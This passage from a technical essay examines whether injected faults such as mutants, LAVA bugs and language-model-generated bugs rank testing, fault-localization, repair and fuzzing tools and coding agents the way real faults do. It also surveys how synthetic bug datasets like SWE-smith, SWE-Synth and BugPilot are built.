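A suite misses the fault only if all its tests miss it. The chance of this is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a suite of five tests and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, for a suite of 20, so the smaller suite detects the fault 41% of the time and the larger one 88% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to each mutant.

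| Size of suite | Average mutation score | Chance of detecting the real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tests | 41% | 41% |
| 20 tests | 88% | 88% |

In a pool with equal numbers of five-test and 20-test suites, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection is about 0.48. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is zero, so a five-test suite that kills 50 mutants is no more likely to detect the fault than one that kills 35. Suite size is a confounder in this example, a third factor that affects both quantities and makes them correlated.

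The suites that Just and colleagues generated certainly varied in size, but not in the way this example assumes:

| Tool and setting | Average number of tests | Suites that detected the real fault |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite, aiming for branch coverage | 21 | 21.1% |
| EvoSuite, aiming to kill mutants | 171 | 24.1% |
| Randoop, allowing null inputs | 7,747 | 18.7% |
| JCrasher | 47,928 | 0.6% |

JCrasher produced by far the largest suites but almost never found the fault, because it only looks for inputs that crash the program. The number of tests therefore cannot explain the differences between tools, though it could still explain some of the differences between suites from the same tool.

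### The correlation at a fixed size

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) set out to remove the effect of test suite size. They used 231 of the Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 real faults from four C programs. For each fault, they combined the developers' tests with automatically generated ones into a large pool. They drew 10,000 suites of random size, up to 20% of the pool, and another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool.

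When test suite size varied, most of the correlations between mutation score and fault detection fell between 0.35 and 0.75, in line with the earlier Java result. When size was fixed, they dropped to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The results were similar for C and Java. The researchers concluded that size explained most of the association, and that using mutants as substitutes for real faults in experiments can be problematic.

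To find out why so little correlation remained, they compared each mutant with the real fault using the Ochiai coefficient, another measure of overlap between the sets of tests that detect two faults. It is 1 if the same tests detect both faults and 0 if no test detects both. For half of the faults, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. So there is usually a mutant that behaves much like the real fault, as the coupling studies had found, but the mutation score counts it the same as the many mutants that behave nothing like the fault.

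Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score at each size against all suites of that size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. Where the gain was significant, it averaged 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the top 25% of suites, the averages were 8 and 18 points.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that mutation scores are nearly useless once suite size is fixed. The relationship may not be linear. Differences among middling scores may mean little, while a suite that scores near the top must kill the difficult mutants, which takes more probing tests. A correlation coefficient averages over the whole range and can hide an effect at one end. The gains also varied greatly by fault, and the researchers found no significant improvement for 40% of the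 Java faults.

### What fixing the size leaves out

Chen and colleagues, who proposed probabilistic coupling, argue that the weak correlations are partly a product of the method, which draws a fixed number of tests at random from a pool. One of their objections is that nobody writes tests this way. A developer writes tests to exercise a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach a set number such as 30, and may put many checks into one test or spread them over several. Tools such as Randoop and EvoSuite build on the tests they have already generated.

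A deeper problem is that suite size and mutation score are so closely related that the data cannot definitively show which of them explains fault detection. If two quantities always moved together, fixing one would also fix the other, leaving no variation to correlate. When researchers draw test suites at random, suite size determines both the probability of detecting the fault and the distribution of mutation scores. Once they fix the size, the only remaining variation comes from which tests happen to be drawn.

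The size of a correlation also depends on how often suites detect the fault. If 99 of 100 suites detect it, nearly all the differences in mutation score are between suites with the same outcome, so the correlation has to be low. Chen and colleagues give the highest possible value when mutation scores follow a bell curve:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault, 0.58 when 90% do, and 0.27 when 99% do. The usual rules of thumb for a "strong" or "weak" correlation are based on a maximum of 1.

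Large random suites are very likely to detect most faults. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A random tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance of including none of those 23. For suites of that size, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.56, and the observed value was 0.31. According to Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used gave detection rates below 10% or above 90% for most of the Java faults.

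They illustrate the effect with four faults. The table gives the observed correlation between mutation score and fault detection at two fixed sizes and with size varying at random.

| Fault | Tests that detect it | Size fixed at 5% of pool | Size fixed at 20% of pool | Size random, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
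| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Almost every suite at these sizes detects Chart-24 and Math-6, so the zeros for those faults are not evidence about mutants. Lang-51 is harder for Papadakis and colleagues to explain. If suite size were creating the correlation, holding size constant should weaken it for every fault, but for Lang-51 the correlation becomes stronger.

This criticism undermines the conclusion that mutation scores are nearly unrelated to real fault detection, but it does not make the earlier, stronger correlations reliable evidence of a relationship. In the example with five and 20 tests, the pooled correlation was 0.48 although the mutants had nothing to do with the fault. The five-test suites in that example could have had a correlation as high as about 0.79, so their correlation of zero reflects the absence of a relationship. A weak correlation at a fixed suite size can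 mean either that the mutants are uninformative or that nearly all the suites had the same outcome, and researchers need the detection rate to tell which.

Chen and colleagues instead used mutants to choose tests, then checked whether those tests detected real faults. Working with the developers' tests for the same 231 Java faults, they built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it killed a mutant that the earlier tests had missed. They built other suites by keeping only tests that covered new code, and compared both kinds with randomly chosen suites of the same size. They ran each procedure 100 times per fault.

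Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both beat random selection. Until the suites had covered all the code they could, coverage worked at least as well as mutants. After that, mutants were still useful, and the best approach at every stage was to start with coverage and then switch to mutants. The researchers also cut suites that detected the fault down to smaller ones that killed all the same mutants. Most of these smaller suites still detected the fault, while suites cut down by coverage lost much of their ability to detect it.

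The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' conclusions suggest. Papadakis and colleagues found that, among test suites of equal size, those with the highest mutation scores detect more real faults. Chen and colleagues found that tests chosen to kill mutants detect more real faults than the same number of random tests. Both results support using mutants to improve a test suite, but neither shows that the mutation score accurately predicts how many real faults a suite will detect.

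### Agent scores and general ability

Agent evaluation has much the same problem. If someone tests a range of models on injected and real faults, the more capable models will probably do better on both, just as larger test suites detect more of each. General ability could make the two scores highly correlated even if the injected faults required none of the specific skills that real repairs need.

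Suppose an evaluator tests three older agents and three newer ones:

| Agent | Injected faults repaired | Real faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20% | 14% |
| Older B | 22% | 12% |
| Older C | 24% | 10% |
| Newer D | 70% | 54% |
| Newer E | 72% | 52% |
| Newer F | 74% | 50% |

The correlation is 0.99 across all six agents but −1 within each generation, where the agent that repairs the most injected faults repairs the fewest real ones. The injected score correctly shows that the newer agents are better, but a company using it to choose between D, E and F would pick the worst of the three.

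A weak correlation among agents of similar ability does not prove that the benchmark is worthless, because their scores may be too close together to rank. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 70% will often score as low as 65% or as high as 75%, so gaps of two points could easily be chance. Comparing only similar agents may also remove the differences in ability that the evaluator wants to measure. If agents repair real faults mainly through general reasoning and programming ability, then an injected score that reflects this ability is useful, even if it measures nothing specific to debugging.

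Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a test suite's size, its adequacy score and the number of faults it detects could be correlated for several reasons. Size could drive the other two, developers who aim for a high adequacy score could end up writing more tests, or a developer's wish to write good tests could increase all three. One cannot tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend stating the assumed causes before choosing an experiment.

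For agents, it is useful to compare the injected-fault score with a score that has little to do with repair, such as one from a general knowledge test. If the general knowledge score predicts success on real faults equally well, the injected faults have added nothing beyond a measure of general ability. Just and colleagues similarly checked whether mutation scores correlated with real fault detection more strongly than coverage did.

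A more direct approach is to keep the model the same and change its tools or procedures, for example by giving it a debugger or a different procedure for reading error messages. Differences in general ability between models then cannot explain the result. If the change that helps most on injected faults also helps most on real ones, the injected faults are a good guide to that kind of improvement.

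## Do injected faults rank debugging tools as real faults do?

Researchers used injected faults to rank debugging tools long before coding agents existed. Some have since repeated these comparisons on real faults. Whether the two rankings agree depends on the task and on the tools' methods.

### How a tool locates a fault

A fault localization tool lists a program's statements in order of how likely each one is to contain the fault. The most studied kind, called spectrum-based, needs only a record of which statements each test ran and whether the test passed. A statement is suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests rarely do. Ochiai, a well-known formula, scores a statement s as follows:

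S(s) = failed(s) / √(totalfailed × (failed(s) + passed(s)))

Here failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run s, and totalfailed is the number of failing tests overall.

The function below calculates what a shop charges for an order. Members should get 10% off, but the programmer typed 0.8 instead of 0.9.

```java
double charge(double sum, boolean member) {
    double shipping = 5;      // A
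    if (sum >= 50)            // B
        shipping = 0;         // C
    if (member)               // D
        sum = sum * 0.8;      // E (faulty)
    return sum + shipping;    // F
}
```

The tests pass for non-members' orders of $20 and $80 but fail for members' orders of the same amounts. A fifth test, for a member's $0 order, passes because any discount on $0 is $0.

| Statement | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
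|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 1 | 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| A, B, D and F | 2 | 3 | 2/√(2 × 5) = 0.63 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50 |

The faulty statement comes first. Researchers often grade such a list by its EXAM score, the position of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements, so lower is better. Here the score is 1/6, or 0.17. If the faulty statement were in the four-way tie, it would take the tie's middle position, 3.5, and the score would be 0.58.

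Mutation-based tools also change each statement and rerun the tests. MUSE treats a statement as suspicious if mutating it makes failing tests pass. Metallaxis applies Ochiai's formula to mutants instead of statements, and counts any change in a test's outcome, even a different error message.

### Ten published comparisons, repeated

Pearson, Campos and colleagues, in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, collected ten published claims that one localization tool beats another, based mostly on evidence from mutants and hand-seeded faults. They rebuilt seven tools on shared code, so that only the methods would differ, and ran them on 310 real faults from Defects4J. They also made 2,995 mutants, each on a statement that a developer had changed to fix one of those faults. Both kinds of fault were therefore in the same places, and the same developer-written tests exposed them.

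On the mutants, all ten differences were statistically significant, and seven went in the published direction. Of those seven, three were small and four were negligible. On the real faults, none of the ten claims was confirmed. Four comparisons went in the opposite direction, and six showed no significant difference.

| Tool | Type | Average EXAM score on mutants | Average EXAM score on real faults |
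|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Mutation | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | Spectrum | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| DStar | Spectrum | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | Spectrum | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | Spectrum | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | Spectrum | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | Mutation | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Spectrum-based tools did somewhat better on real faults than on mutants, while mutation-based tools did much worse. The difficulty skew ran in opposite directions for the two types, so the ranking broke down. The seven tools form 21 pairs, and the two columns put only 12 of those pairs in the same order. (The spectrum-based tools' better scores on real faults may owe something to a generous rule. When a fault covered several statements, a tool succeeded in this comparison as soon as it listed one of them.)

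Still, the results on mutants and real faults are closer than "none of the ten claims held up" suggests. Two of the four reversals concern MUSE, which earlier papers had found better than Op2 and Tarantula. MUSE had a worse average than both on the new mutants as well as on the real faults, so only the earlier papers' results differ. DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula also come in the same order in both columns, though the differences between them on real faults are too small to be significant. Mutants and real faults give opposite results only in the other two reversals, where Op2 and Metallaxis each narrowly beat Ochiai on the mutants and narrowly lost to it on the real faults.

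The result for Metallaxis also depends on the choice of average. It did better than Ochiai on 168 of the real faults and worse on 124, but its failures were bad enough to greatly lower its mean score. Someone who cared about the typical fault would choose Metallaxis over Ochiai for both real and injected faults.

The smaller number of real faults does not explain the lack of significance on them. When Pearson and colleagues averaged the results for the mutants belonging to each real fault, leaving 310 data points, the differences between tools on mutants remained significant. They also found that each tool's performance on mutants correlated at most moderately with its performance on real faults, and usually weakly or negligibly.

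### Why the order changed

MUSE has an unfair advantage on mutants. If a mutation rule has changed `a + b` to `a - b`, MUSE will eventually change it back, because it makes similar changes everywhere. All the failing tests then pass, and MUSE ranks the statement as much more suspicious. A single change of this kind can almost never undo a real fault. MUSE did better than Op2 on 63% of the mutants but on only 37% of the real faults.

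Pearson and colleagues also changed MUSE's definition of a kill. The change made MUSE worse on mutants that a second mutation can reverse, but much better on real faults. A developer who tuned MUSE on mutants could easily have rejected this improvement.

Metallaxis has a different problem. About 10% of the real faults involve a statement that the mutation tool cannot change, often because the result would not compile. Deleting a `return`, for example, can leave a function with no value to return. Such statements go to the end of the list. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016), a longer report on the same research, gives the example of a tool that ranks 900 of a program's 1,000 statements. A faulty statement among the other 100 counts as number 950. This problem cannot happen when the fault is a mutant made by the same mutation tool,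 because the tool has already changed the faulty statement.

Real faults also differ from mutants in structure. A mutant has one wrong statement, but 76% of real fixes span several statements, and 30% only add code. When a fix only adds code, every existing statement may be correct, and the tool has to identify where code is missing. For example, one fix in the Closure compiler added a check for a case the programmer had forgotten. The check could have gone in any of three places, so the researchers accepted all three as correct answers.

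It is unclear how much these differences in shape contributed. The researchers still found no significant relationship between the rankings when they kept only single-line faults, which should be most like mutants, or only faults of omission. But with seven tools, two rankings must agree on about 18 of the 21 pairs of tools for the relationship to be significant on a standard test, so this check could have missed a moderate one.

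Relying on mutants may also have misdirected research. Most papers on spectrum-based localization had proposed or compared formulas, but on real faults, the choice of formula explained at most 2% of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for differences between faults.

### Putting tests in order

Large projects can have thousands of tests. Test prioritization tools order them so that the ones likely to fail run early. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* compares eight of these tools on 357 real faults and on mutants of the same five Java programs.

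For a single fault, the usual score is 1 − p/n + 1/(2n), where n is the number of tests and p is the position of the first one that detects the fault. With 100 tests, a tool scores 0.905 if the tenth test is the first to detect the fault and 0.605 if the fortieth is. The table gives average scores, and its last column leaves out trivial and redundant mutants.

| Technique | Real faults | All mutants | Fewer mutants |
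|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| String distance | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Adaptive random | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Coverage, total | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Genetic search | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Call graph, additional | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Call graph, total | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Coverage, additional | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The average score is 0.63 on real faults and 0.81 on all the mutants, so the full set of mutants is too easy. Removing the trivial and redundant mutants lowers the average to 0.60, close to the average on real faults, but it doesn't bring the ranking of the tools closer to their ranking on real faults. The study uses Kendall's τ to measure agreement between two rankings. τ is the number of pairs of tools that are in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical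 rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.14 for all the mutants, so 16 of the 28 pairs were in the same order, and −0.07 for the reduced set. An evaluator can therefore match the average difficulty of real faults and still rank the tools wrongly.

Most of the disagreement comes from one technique, "coverage, additional", which repeatedly chooses the test that runs the most code not yet covered by earlier tests. It came first on both sets of mutants and last on real faults. Among the other seven techniques, 16 of the 21 pairs are in the same order on all mutants as on real faults. The study suggests that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are, which would favor a technique that quickly covers the whole program. However, the order on real faults is uncertain, because the differences among the eight techniques there were not statistically significant.

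Agreement also varied greatly by program. The researchers made separate sets of mutants with each of 15 rules. In the Closure compiler, τ was between 0.5 and 0.86 for every rule. In Lang, a library of utilities for text and arrays, it was zero or negative for all but one rule. Developers fixed many of Closure's bugs by changing a condition, as mutation rules do, while fixes in Lang more often involved larger changes such as adding exception handlers. Coupling seems to matter too. Across the five programs, τ averaged 0.29 for real faults coupled to mutants and zero for those that no suitable rule could imitate.

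The rankings agreed much better when the score accounted for the tests' running time. With all mutants, τ rose to 0.57. Under this score, adaptive random testing came first and "coverage, total" last on real faults and on both sets of mutants. Part of this agreement probably reflects test speed rather than the faults. "Coverage, total" starts with the tests that run the most code, which are often slow, and equally slow whether the fault is real or injected.

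### Repairing code

Automatic repair tools are more like coding agents, and injected faults ranked them more as real faults did. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024) tested 12 tools on 140 real single-line bugs from Defects4J and 1,700 mutants from the same 17 projects. They told each tool which line was faulty. The table shows how often each tool produced a patch that compiled to the same instructions as the correct program.

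| Tool | Type | Real bugs repaired | Mutants repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | Learned | 34% | 70% |
| RewardRepair | Learned | 31% | 56% |
| Recoder | Learned | 27% | 45% |
| TBar | Traditional | 26% | 22% |
| SelfAPR | Learned | 25% | 68% |
| CURE | Learned | 19% | 39% |
| SequenceR | Learned | 19% | 42% |
| PraPR | Traditional | 14% | 13% |
| SimFix | Traditional | 12% | 10% |
| CoCoNut | Learned | 11% | 33% |
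| Edits | Learned | 4% | 6% |
| Tufano | Learned | 4% | 8% |

Most of the learned tools repaired roughly twice as large a share of mutants as of real bugs, so their repair rates on mutants are a poor estimate of their repair rates on real bugs. Mutants are much better for ranking the tools, since 56 of the 66 pairs of tools are in the same order on both kinds of bug (τ = 0.70).

Most of the mistakes involve either TBar or SelfAPR. TBar and the other traditional tools, which mostly rely on hand-written repair patterns, repaired slightly fewer mutants than real bugs, so testing on mutants understates them relative to the learned tools. SelfAPR's developers trained it on about a million artificial bugs, made by altering the same projects used in the test. It came fifth on real bugs but was almost level with AlphaRepair on mutants, like the hypothetical agent C in the first section.

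The measure of success misses some correct fixes. People who read the patches for real bugs found that PraPR had correctly fixed 37, but only 20 of those fixes compiled to the same instructions as the developer's. Nobody read the patches for mutants because there were too many, so PraPR's score on mutants may also be too low.

The ranking on mutants also depends on the mix of mutation rules. Ouyang and colleagues separately compared the tools on 100 mutants from each of seven rules. AlphaRepair repaired 74 of the 100 faults in comparison operators but only two of the 100 in shift operators, which are rare in ordinary code. PraPR repaired six of the comparison faults and 67 of the shift faults. Across all seven rules, SelfAPR came first with 441 repairs out of 700, and AlphaRepair fell to third with 287. AlphaRepair had led on the random sample of 1,700 mutants only because that sample contained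 fewer of the rare operators.

Real bugs have a similar problem, which makes the mutants' record look better. Ouyang and colleagues split the real bugs into 76 from projects in an older version of Defects4J and 64 from projects added later. On the older bugs, Recoder and TBar tied for first place with 32 correct repairs each, and AlphaRepair came fifth with 29. On the newer bugs, AlphaRepair came first with 21, while Recoder and TBar had eight each. Developers had tested many of these tools on the older bugs, and the researchers suspect overfitting. AlphaRepair also came first on the mutants, which matches the result on the newer real bugs but not the older ones.

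### Looking for crashes

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Researchers often compare fuzzers on bugs injected by LAVA, which adds memory errors to C programs. A typical LAVA bug makes the program crash if four bytes of the input equal a particular number.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different injected bugs. The programs also contained at least 50 previously reported real bugs, but no fuzzer found any of them. Because all eight fuzzers tied at zero on the real bugs, the experiment cannot show whether the injected bugs ranked them correctly.

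The experiment's setup partly explains that zero. Most of the real bugs needed a memory checker that the researchers had not turned on. The 17 real bugs in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, could appear only with command-line options that the researchers did not use. In a later experiment by other researchers, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in another of the programs.

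The researchers also found that the injected bugs were in very different places from the real ones. In three programs with known real bugs, about 85% of the injected bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. In `file`, which identifies file types, two of the real bugs were at least two functions away from that code. The injected bugs were closer because LAVA puts them along a path that the program takes on a sample input, which guarantees that they can be triggered but also that they are near code that runs often.

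Fuzzers can also find injected bugs by exploiting how the bugs were made. AFL, one of the fuzzers, found 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own. When the researchers gave it a list of constants extracted from the program, it found 655, because the list included the numbers that trigger the bugs. Such lists also help with real software, but real bugs rarely depend on a single number in this way. LAVA's developers had tried to make the bugs harder to find by using equations with three input values, such as xy − z = C, but some fuzzers solved them by setting x and y to zero, which leaves a simple condition on z.

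QSYM, which works out what input would satisfy a condition in the code, found the most injected bugs in ten of the 16 newer test programs. It also reached the most code in eight of them, a measure that does not depend on the injected bugs. Reaching more code is a reason to expect QSYM to do well on real bugs, but it does not show that QSYM does.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) evaluates fuzzers with mutants instead. Mutation rules avoid LAVA's magic numbers, but the fuzzer comparison shows that where the bugs are placed also needs checking.

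### When a ranking carries over

Large differences between tools are more likely than small ones to appear on both injected and real faults. AlphaRepair repaired almost ten times as many real bugs as Tufano, so injected faults would have to favor Tufano very heavily to reverse that order. The spectrum-based formulas perform almost identically on real faults, so there is hardly any ranking for injected faults to predict.

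Rankings also hold up better among tools that work in similar ways. Pairs of learned repair tools ranked in the same order on mutants and real bugs in 32 of 36 cases, compared with 21 of 27 for pairs of one learned and one traditional tool. Coding agents that use similar language models and commands also work alike, which supports using injected faults to rank them. It also helps if the faults being compared are similar. Every bug in the repair study was on a single line, and the tools were given its location. An agent usually has to find the fault as well, and the evidence from fault localization is much less encouraging.

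The worst errors came from tools that could exploit the way the faults were made. MUSE could reverse a mutation, AFL could look up a number, and SelfAPR had been trained on similar bugs. An agent could likewise benefit from remembering the original code or training on similar bugs. An evaluator can check for this by generating a second set of bugs in a different way. If an agent's rank changes sharply between the two sets, at least one ranking reflects how the bugs were generated as much as the agent's debugging ability.

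## How bugs for coding agents are made, and how closely they resemble real ones

Language models allow more ways of making bugs for coding agents than mutation tools did, because they can rewrite whole functions, add features and write bug reports. Each method produces bugs with distinct characteristics.

### From working code to a repair task

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, set out a production line that several later groups have adapted. They took 128 popular Python projects, had an agent install each one, and checked that more than 80% of its tests passed. They then made about 100,000 candidate bugs and kept 50,137. The whole dataset cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time. Each task goes through the same steps:

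1. Change the working code.
2. Run the project's tests, and keep the change only if a test that used to pass now fails.
3. Show a language model the change, a failing test and the test output, and have it write an issue report.
4. Give the agent the broken code and the report, but not the original code.

Scoring works as in SWE-bench.

The failing-test filter keeps only bugs that existing tests catch. In Flask, a web framework, Yang and colleagues found that the 11 SWE-bench tasks break 15 of the project's 207 tests (7%), while 267 model-made bugs break 422 of 474 (89%). Much of that gap exists because there are 24 times as many model-made bugs. But the researchers also reasonably expect a difference because developers write most tests alongside working code, to protect behaviour that is already correct, and well-run projects rarely accept a change that breaks a test. Many injected bugs are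 therefore of a kind that would not normally reach users.

Baidu's Qianfan Team (2026) call this problem the "Verification Coverage Paradox" in *SWE-Hub*. Existing tests may be least able to confirm the most severe and subtle bugs. They suggest writing a new test whenever a plausible bug breaks none of the old ones, and keeping the bug if the new test fails on the broken code and passes on the original. Yang and colleagues also discard any change that makes the tests run for more than two minutes, which excludes many infinite loops and severe slowdowns.

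The issue report has a different bias, because the model that writes it has seen the cause of the bug, while a user who reports a real bug usually knows only the symptoms. Yang and colleagues told the model to imitate a real issue and show how to reproduce the problem, without explaining the cause or naming the failing test. They did not check whether the reports were too vague or revealed the solution. The Qianfan Team added a filter that rejects any report that attributes the bug to a particular function or file, or proposes a fix.

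Hiding the original code matters because an agent that finds it can fix the bug completely by undoing the change. Hiding the tests matters too, but SWE-smith, unlike SWE-bench, leaves the failing tests in the project, where the agent can find and run them. Yang and colleagues therefore say that SWE-smith's tasks, as they stand, are suitable for training agents but not for evaluating them.

### Breaking code on purpose

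Yang and colleagues used several ways of changing the code, with very different results:

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a fixed rule | 40% | 5 |
| Tell a model to break a function | 56% | 3 |
| Have a model rewrite a function it cannot see | 35% | 24 |
| Undo a past change | 34% | 14 |
| Combine bugs that already work | 97% | 11 |

The 13 fixed rules resemble those of mutation testing, though some make larger changes. They include changing an operator, deleting a loop, and shuffling the lines of a function. Swapping the two branches of a conditional broke a test about half the time, but shuffling the functions in a class did so only 2% of the time, because Python programs seldom depend on their order.

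To get subtler bugs, the researchers gave a model a working function and told it to add a logical error that would break existing tests. Each request included three suggestions, drawn at random from a list of nine, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or mishandling an empty input. The researchers also had to forbid comments about the bug, because the model otherwise tended to point out what it had done.

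DebugBench, whose creators had GPT-4 plant bugs in solutions to programming exercises, shows what happens without such precautions. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports that 832 of its 1,414 buggy Python programs are not valid Python, so an agent can find the fault by trying to run the program. Some of the bugs are marked with the comment "Here is the bug".

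Each of these bugs is in one function, or in a few functions that a builder broke separately. The Qianfan Team wanted failures that appear far from their cause. Their agent looks for code that the tests run and other parts of the program depend on. It picks a plausible excuse for editing that code, such as making it faster, and rewrites it in a way that violates an assumption made elsewhere. For example, a function that always returned its results in order might stop doing so. The function still looks reasonable, and the error appears in another module that relied on the order.

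### Bugs from honest attempts

A model can also produce bugs while trying to write correct code. In the rewriting method, Yang and colleagues delete the body of a function, leave its name, inputs and description, and ask a model to write the body again, without mentioning bugs. If the new version fails a test, they use it as a task.

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) does the same with functions and whole classes, which it calls components. One example is a class in Pydantic, a library for checking data, that converts data to and from Base64, a text format. In one rewrite, the model omitted the handling of invalid input. In another, it called `b64encode` where the original called `encodebytes`. Both functions encode the data, but `encodebytes` also inserts line breaks, and this difference made a test fail. A programmer who did not know the library well could easily make either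 mistake.

Pham and colleagues chose some components at random and others according to how many tests run them. With the second method, the chance of choosing component c is

P(c) = deg(c) / Σ deg(cᵢ)

where deg(c) is the number of tests that run c and the sum covers all the components. This favours code that is central to the program, but also code that is already well tested. They made 21,804 rewrites and kept the 9,459 that failed a test.

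In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) have an agent think of a new feature for an existing project and add it, making related changes in at least two files. They tell the agent not to break anything. If a test fails when the agent has finished, the result is a bug, and if none fails, the agent keeps changing the code until one does. They call this method FeatAdd and compare it with BugInstruct, in which they tell an agent to plant bugs deliberately.

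Bugs from rewriting and FeatAdd come closest in origin to the definition of a real fault, because the model is trying to write correct software. Both methods also resemble the growing share of real development in which agents write the code. But a developer who adds a feature and sees a test fail will normally fix the problem before release. FeatAdd captures the program when the test fails, so it collects mistakes that ordinary testing would have caught and omits those that testing would have missed.

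Some of the supposed mistakes are reasonable changes that make a test fail. In one FeatAdd example, the agent added a "technology" category to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because the new category wasn't on its fixed list. A developer would have updated the list, but the issue report in the resulting task describes the category as unexpected, and the agent attempting the task has to remove it. In another example, a test that checks the colour contrast of a text highlighter's styles fails with a message that begins "congrats, you improved a contrast!"

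### Bugs from real mistakes

The most direct way to get a realistic bug is to bring back an old one. Yang and colleagues have a model remove a past change from a project's current code. They need a model because the surrounding code has usually changed since then, so the standard command for reversing a change fails.

They tested this method on 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, another web framework, and recovered the bug in 92 of them. In 84 cases the restored bug broke exactly the same tests as the original, and in the other eight it broke only some of them, because developers had since removed the rest. This is much better evidence of realism than a resemblance in size or style. But SWE-bench's creators had already selected these changes because each one resolved a reported issue. In the full dataset, the researchers undo changes whether or not an issue was attached, so some tasks may require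 the agent to restore a feature instead of repairing a fault.

Undoing changes also cannot produce more bugs than a project's history contains. Chen and colleagues get around this limit in SWE-at-Scale by training a model on 13,407 real fixes in reverse. Given the corrected file, the model learns to produce the edit that brings the bug back. It can then plant similar bugs in files it wasn't trained on. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the bug in words, and another model implements the description as an ordinary request to change the code. The request doesn't mention that the result will be wrong.

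Szalontai and colleagues used a similar approach for small standalone programs. They collected 10,310 pairs of rejected and accepted answers that the same person had submitted to the same programming problem, and trained a model to turn the accepted answer into the rejected one. The model writes a diff, which marks the lines to delete and insert. When models had to write out the whole program instead, many returned it unchanged. The researchers kept only pairs in which the two programs were similar, so their model learned from small mistakes and not from answers that needed a completely different approach.

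### Size and spread

People who call injected bugs realistic can mean that the changes are as large and as spread out as real ones, that the types of bug occur in the same proportions as in real software, or that engineers cannot tell the bugs from real ones. A dataset can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

Sonwane and colleagues measured the size of the changes in five datasets. R2E-Gym, like the undoing method, reverses changes that people made.

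| Dataset | Average length of change (tokens) | Average files changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 394 | 1.2 |
| R2E-Gym (reversed human changes) | 353 | 2.6 |
| SWE-smith | 598 | 1.2 |
| BugInstruct | 435 | 1.3 |
| FeatAdd | 4,376 | 4.2 |

By this measure, FeatAdd is the least realistic of the synthetic datasets. Its changes are 11 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, although more than half of the lines are documentation and about half of the files are new. SWE-smith and BugInstruct are much closer. SWE-smith's fixes are short and mostly confined to one file, as are the real fixes in SWE-bench Verified, although Sonwane and colleagues criticise SWE-smith for this.

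The comparison is unfair to FeatAdd, however, because SWE-bench supplies the developer's fix, not the change that introduced the bug. In a real project, someone may add a feature in 400 lines and fix the bug it caused in five. In SWE-smith, the fix normally just reverses the edit that introduced the bug. In FeatAdd, an agent may be able to fix the bug and leave most of the new feature alone. A fair comparison would therefore use the shortest changes that fix FeatAdd bugs and compare those with the developers' fixes.

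Chen and colleagues report that the bugs from SWE-at-Scale change 18.8 lines on average, compared with 14.3 in SWE-bench Verified. They left out bugs made by rewriting, because a model that rewrites a function changes many lines unrelated to the fault. This also explains why rewriting has the highest figure in Yang and colleagues' results, at 24 lines. Pham and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring repairs instead, which change an average of 5.7 lines in 1.06 files. But they could measure only the 1,661 of 9,459 bugs that their agent repaired, which were probably the simpler ones.

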